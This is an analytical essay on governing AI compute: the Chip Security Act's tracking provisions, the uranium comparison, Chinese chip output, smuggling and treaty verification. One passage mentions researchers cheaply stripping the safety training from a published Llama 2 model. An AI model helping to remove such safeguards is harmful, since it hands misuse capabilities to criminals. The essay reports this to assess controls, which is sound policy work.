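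In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, notes that the committee's text of March 2026 extended the main deadline from the original 180 days to a year. She also argues that the register should be compulsory, and that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a dishonest buyer could prepare for them. Her point about audits is sound, since even chemical weapons inspectors, who work mostly with honest firms, give only 48 hours' notice.

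The June text also loosens the reporting duty. The March text required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a check could not confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June text, the rule "may include" that duty. Without it, a company could run the checks, find that some chips had stopped responding and tell nobody.

The defence bill is a good vehicle for the chip measures because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026, the day of Huang's hearing, Tim Scott signalled support for adding them (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that congressional leaders would soon publish the text. Another of the three bills would bar sales to China of chips in the class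 of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Beijing had denounced the package in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

### Security, privacy and lost sales

Nvidia opposes such measures with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Any hacker or spy who found a hidden way into a chip could use it, as well as the government. The campaign group overstates the text when it replies that the Act prohibits these things. The Act says that nothing in it directs officials to require a kill switch or anything that meaningfully weakens a chip's security. That clause does not forbid officials from requiring a kill switch, and another clause preserves all their other powers over exports.

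The timing method addresses the worry better because it needs only software that signs a number, and the bill does not require physical changes to chips to locate them. Foreign buyers may still distrust the method. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged flaws in the H20 even when no such law existed.

Tracking raises privacy concerns for lawful customers. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware monitoring could be used to watch legitimate users unreasonably. A landmark server's check reveals roughly where a chip is and when it answered, but nothing about the work it is doing. Export control requires only country-level location, so the system need not record anything more precise. Some customers, such as banks and defence ministries, keep their machines off the internet. The bill allows audits for them, though an audit reveals more to the visitor than a timed signal would. The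 bill also asks officials to be flexible in countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

Chip makers' greatest fear is that customers will buy elsewhere. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would need ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million over about five years. It puts the cost to companies below $214 million a year, but this covers only the duty to supply information on request. It excludes the cost of fitting and running the mechanisms, because the office does not count licence conditions as a mandate.

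Supporters reply that tracking could increase sales. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) argued that better detection would allow looser export controls and larger shipments to more countries. Six companies that track sensitive goods, and would profit from the law, made a similar case to Congress, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. The argument holds only if the government relaxes its licensing in return. The June text asks officials for recommendations on doing so but does not oblige them to act. It lets them waive the requirements if foreign chips that need no tracking become plentiful enough to hurt American makers.

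### When a chip does not answer

A missed signal usually has a harmless cause, such as a repair, a power cut or a network fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that exporters track a million chips and that smugglers have diverted 10,000 of them, all of which miss a monthly check. If 2 per cent of the other chips also miss the check, that adds 19,800 harmless cases, and only about a third of the chips that missed it have been diverted.

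Most harmless chips start signalling again, however. If only one in a thousand is still silent after three months without an explanation from its owner, 990 harmless chips remain alongside the 10,000 diverted ones, so about nine in ten silent chips are diverted and worth inspecting. Officials review the paperwork for a sale only once, but a signal lets them check the chip every month with almost no burden on an honest owner.

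By then the diverted chips have had three months to disappear. An inspector would find an empty rack, which may be enough to convict the first buyer but does not recover the chips. The benefit is mostly in preventing the next sale, because a buyer whose chips stop responding can lose its supplier within months instead of years. That depends on the seller or BIS acting on the result, and GAO found in 2004 that the licensing system seldom did.

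## How far AI compute resembles the earlier goods

If AI chips reported their location every month, officials could track them more easily than they tracked milling machines or drums of thiodiglycol. Many researchers think chips have other advantages for regulators too, and that governments can control computing power more easily than any other ingredient of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of this argument. Several of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI.

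Developers make a model from data, algorithms (the methods by which it learns) and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because of four properties:

- Detectability: training a leading model takes thousands of chips, in buildings that can draw more than 100 megawatts. The world had about 140 data centres of that size in 2023.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once somebody has published it.
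- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and read their speed from the specifications.
- Concentration: in early 2024 the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactured most of those chips, and Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

These chips made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a licensing rule limited to them would leave nearly all of the electronics trade unaffected. But almost all of their buyers are harmless, so officials would still need a way to decide whom to refuse.

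### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium. An enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to a low level for power stations or a high level for bombs. Similarly, a data centre turns data into a model of greater or lesser ability. Its chips correspond to the plant's centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich the uranium. Nuclear inspectors keep records of material from the mine onwards, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could keep similar records of chips.

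Fewer companies supply AI chips than nuclear equipment. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts only one to three companies at many steps in the production of AI chips.

Sastry and colleagues also point out where the comparison fails. Detectors at ports can pick up uranium by its radiation, but they can't find chips this way. And a country that obtains a bomb design still needs uranium to build the bomb, whereas someone who downloads a trained model can use it without the cluster that trained it.

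### Who makes the chips now

Critics of compute controls expect the concentration to fade, and by number of chips it already has. Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025 and took 41 per cent of their home market, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that they will ship 2.12 million high-end chips in 2026, about 13 per cent of the world market and 136 per cent more than in 2025. That growth rate implies only about 900,000 chips in 2025, so the two firms are evidently counting different products.

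China's share is much smaller when measured in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 with the combined power of 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips with the power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's on these estimates, and at most 6 per cent within Epoch AI's range. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made generous assumptions about Huawei's factories and still got similar results. Its *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei at 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

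Even that output depends on foreign parts. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these parts in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside the processor), its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

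Chip design has become less concentrated. DIGITIMES names five Chinese designers (Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Hygon), and Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design chips in the United States. Nine designers would fall within the range of 6 to 59 for nuclear goods. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of chips it designed itself. Supply is now most concentrated in chip factories, the machines that print chips, and memory.

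Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A government that wanted reports on most large clusters would need to deal with only a few companies, all American.

Buyers that America refuses to supply may eventually be able to turn to Huawei. The company plans to sell its next chip, the Ascend 960, from 2027 and is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). For now it has few chips to spare, because it cannot meet Chinese demand on its own.

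### Chips have no bomb grade

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that nuclear controls depend on a line between civilian and military use that AI lacks. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States therefore has arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to let them have nuclear power without those processes. The line is less clear than Klyman and Piliero suggest, since France extracts plutonium to fuel its power stations. But an inspector who finds bomb-grade uranium where a government has declared only reactor fuel has strong evidence of cheating. No measurement of a chip or a cluster would give comparable evidence, because the same model might help one chemist design a medicine and another make a poison.

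Supporters of strict limits accept much of this. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a treaty advocate grants that private companies build AI, while governments own nuclear weapons, and that more powerful AI systems are also more dangerous. A limit on power would therefore also hold back the most useful systems.

In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj, who reports having advised the US government on chip export controls, raises a different objection to the uranium comparison. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so governments can watch the uranium closely and leave everyone who uses the electricity alone. Chips are general-purpose, so a government that wanted to stop only dangerous computing would have to watch the people doing the computing. The blogger spent months looking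 for a technical way to avoid this and concluded that there was probably none.

This is a serious objection to any scheme for policing what people compute, but a weaker one to controls on who may buy large numbers of chips. The blogger accepts that some export controls and identity checks are justified.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that even one old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. It concludes that governments should not expect to stop AI from spreading in the way they have tried to stop nuclear weapons. But this gradual rise in value also makes leaks easier to tolerate. A country that smuggles a few dozen kilograms of bomb-grade uranium may have a weapon, while one that smuggles a few thousand chips still has far less computing power than its rival.

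### The same computing does more each year

Sastry and colleagues name three conditions that help compute controls work: a given AI capability takes a great deal of computing, computing is expensive, and large amounts of it require large data centres. All three are weakening, because developers are finding more efficient algorithms, a dollar buys more computing power, and engineers are learning to split one training run between several sites.

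The effect of better algorithms is easy to express. If they divide the computing needed for a given ability by g each year, then:

computing needed after t years = computing needed today ÷ gᵗ

If g were 2, a rate invented for illustration, the computation needed for a given ability would halve every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. About 760 rented H100s, the trigger in the November 2026 rule, would need more than four years at full speed to do the run today, but just over six months to do the equivalent run three years from now. To keep the same ability out of reach, officials would have to halve the trigger every year, and it would cover more and more ordinary customers.

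In the 1990s, limits on computers faced only upward pressure, and officials raised them whenever ordinary machines got faster. A limit on AI computing also faces upward pressure as chips improve, but better algorithms create pressure to lower it.

Sastry and colleagues answer that leading developers also gain from better algorithms. As long as larger runs keep producing better models, the best models will still need more computing than most organisations can get. A control can therefore keep a rival behind the leaders for years, but it can only delay when that rival reaches any given ability. They conclude that society should use the delay to prepare defences.

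Developers can also use more computing after training. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a reasoning model can gain abilities by computing for longer on each question, with no new training run. He gives this as one reason why training compute is not a permanent measure. A rule that counts only training operations would miss that gain, but a limit on the number of chips would still restrict it, because the extra computing also needs chips.

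Some dangerous models may never need much computing. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ operations to train. That is under a thousandth of the threshold of 10²⁶ at which the United States briefly planned to control model weights.

### Three aims

Governments may want to control compute to deny it to a rival state, to keep dangerous AI from criminals, or to check that two rivals are keeping an agreed limit. American policy has not always been clear about which of these goals it serves. In January 2026 the United States reopened sales of H200 chips to China while Congress moved to restrict Chinese access to rented chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes these moves as "mixed signals" about what the country wanted to achieve.

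| Aim | Who must cooperate | Closest earlier case | Where the case stops fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny chips to a rival state | Supplier countries and their firms | The CoCom embargo | China can use and copy technology better than the Soviet Union could |
| Keep AI from criminals | Suppliers and the buyers' governments | Notice before shipping drug precursors | A criminal can download a model and run it on a few chips |
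| Verify a mutual limit | The rival itself | Inspections of chemical plants | Inspecting a cluster could reveal military and commercial secrets |

How closely compute resembles an earlier good depends on whether the aim is to deny it to rivals or to verify an agreement. CoCom restricted exports to the Soviet Union without its agreement, so it is a poor guide to verification. The chemical weapons treaty is a poor guide to denial because its members promise to share chemicals for peaceful purposes.

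### Denying a rival

Chips suit this aim best because no one has to work out what a buyer will compute, and suppliers need only agree on which buyers to refuse. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 per cent of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China made for itself.

Smuggling has reduced the effect of export controls on AI chips without eliminating it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power, but less than 3 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, or about ten days' production.

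Customs records can also help to detect such trade. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. Most mismatches of this kind in the chemical trade probably have innocent causes. The two customs services may also treat goods in transit differently, but a sixfold gap over two years is harder to explain by late paperwork.

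Opponents of denial say it is losing its effect or backfiring. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it outdated to see American chips as a permanent chokepoint. The legal and security site Lawfare suggests that denial pushed China to build a cheaper, open alternative and give it away. Chinese models with published weights accounted for under 2 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024, and about 61 per cent among its top models in 2026.

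Those figures cover models, not chips, and only on one platform. They show that Chinese developers found many users despite the controls, but not that the controls caused this. The estimates for Huawei suggest that any lasting damage to American suppliers' position has not yet shown up in chip production.

### Keeping AI from criminals

Drug traffickers need a steady supply of chemicals, because each batch uses them up. A criminal who wants help from AI needs a finished model, which someone else has already paid to train, and enough chips to run it. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who spent $200 and used one graphics processor to strip the safety training from a version of Llama 2, a model Meta had published. An export licence for data-centre chips does not prevent this, and a limit low enough to prevent it would cover gaming computers.

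Compute controls can still help with the most capable models while developers keep them on their own servers. A criminal would then have to steal the weights, get past the developer's safeguards, or rent a cluster large enough to train a similar model. Identity checks on people who rent very large clusters could block the last route. The checks would inconvenience few others, since Sastry and colleagues calculated in 2024 that renting enough chips for 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million.

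### Verifying a mutual limit

Daley examines the hardest case, an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, and could not carry it out without monitoring. He assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress, and accepts that a country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

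He places a training cluster between a missile silo and a biotechnology laboratory. Like a silo, it is easy to see, since it needs a large building, a great deal of power and thousands of chips from a few factories. But its use is hard to determine, as with a laboratory, because the same chips may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and weapons programmes. An operator can switch between these uses by loading a different program, which is faster than converting any chemical plant.

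In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, a cluster therefore combines low distinguishability with high integration. Limiting the amount of computing makes the low distinguishability matter less, because a monitor needs to know only how much the cluster computed, not its purpose. The risk to secrets remains, because to check the amount, the monitor may want to see how many chips there are, how they connect, how busy they are and what data moves between them. Those records could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and how a company trains its best models.

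Daley expects these problems to make one another worse. Fear of spying leads each side to restrict access, which leaves doubt about cheating. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. Better AI does not end this cycle, because software that can detect a forbidden run can also extract more secrets from harmless records. In the test-ban talks of early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Neither number was based on scientific measurement, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

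Researchers are looking for checks that reveal less. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, note that rules based on training compute currently rely on developers' own reports. They propose a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. Daley doubts that anyone has yet shown such methods to be safe against a hostile state, and even a perfect proof about a declared cluster would not reveal a hidden cluster.

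Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, notes that nuclear inspections focused on declared sites, especially before the 1990s, and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Other governments discovered the hidden programmes, or the countries running them gave them up, before they produced a weapon. Tracking chips from the factory onwards would make a hidden AI cluster harder to assemble, but only if every country that makes advanced chips took part, including China.

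*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) studies 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties and proposes a new inspectorate that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual readings would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. Reluctance to do so has kept members of the chemical weapons treaty from ever demanding a challenge inspection. But inspectors cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing by its electricity use, so automatic triggers would also send them to many harmless sites. Inspectors would be expensive, since senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for nuclear and chemical inspectors.

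Belfield suggests an incentive borrowed from the nuclear treaty. Only countries that accepted inspection of their AI industry could import advanced chips. The incentive would work best on countries that want American chips and cannot make their own. China has reportedly turned H200s away, so it might not accept inspectors to get them. Belfield says the case for such an agreement weakens if algorithms improve greatly or developers learn to train large models across many sites.

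NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability, and rivals as competing over its inputs, such as chips, factories and talent. That description counts against a treaty, but it also gives each side a reason to deny the other those inputs.

### Each good beside an AI chip

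| Good | Copyable | Suppliers | Pace of improvement | Where the comparison with AI chips breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial chemicals | No | Thousands of plants | Very slow | The amount needed for a weapon hardly changes |
| Drug precursors | No | Many | Slow, but traffickers find substitutes quickly | Most importing governments want to stop the diversion |
| Machine tools | No | Few for the most precise | Slow | One machine is enough to make a dangerous part |
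| Older computers | No | Few, then many | Very fast | Buyers could match them with ordinary parts from many makers |
| Encryption | Yes | Anyone with the skill | Slow once keys were long enough | A user needed no scarce equipment |
| Satellites | No, but their images are | Few | Moderate | Countries buy a few, and rockets launch them in plain view |
| AI chips | No, but trained models are | Few factories, about nine designers | Very fast | |

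The table leaves out benign share, which is high for all seven goods.

Of the earlier goods, computers most resemble AI chips in how fast they improve, how they are used and how buyers combine them. The average Nvidia chip made in 2026 has nearly four times the computing power of an H100, which first shipped in 2022. But nobody can yet build a leading AI cluster from the kind of ordinary parts that made the old limits on computers ineffective.

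Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast AI with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use. Precursors such as thiodiglycol are a fairer comparison, and inspectors have learned to handle them. But inspectors have not faced a dangerous quantity that keeps changing. A tonne of mustard gas takes as much thiodiglycol today as it did in 1993, so a threshold in tonnes can last for decades. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change substantially every 6 to 24 months, while members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than two years to add the Novichok agents to its list.
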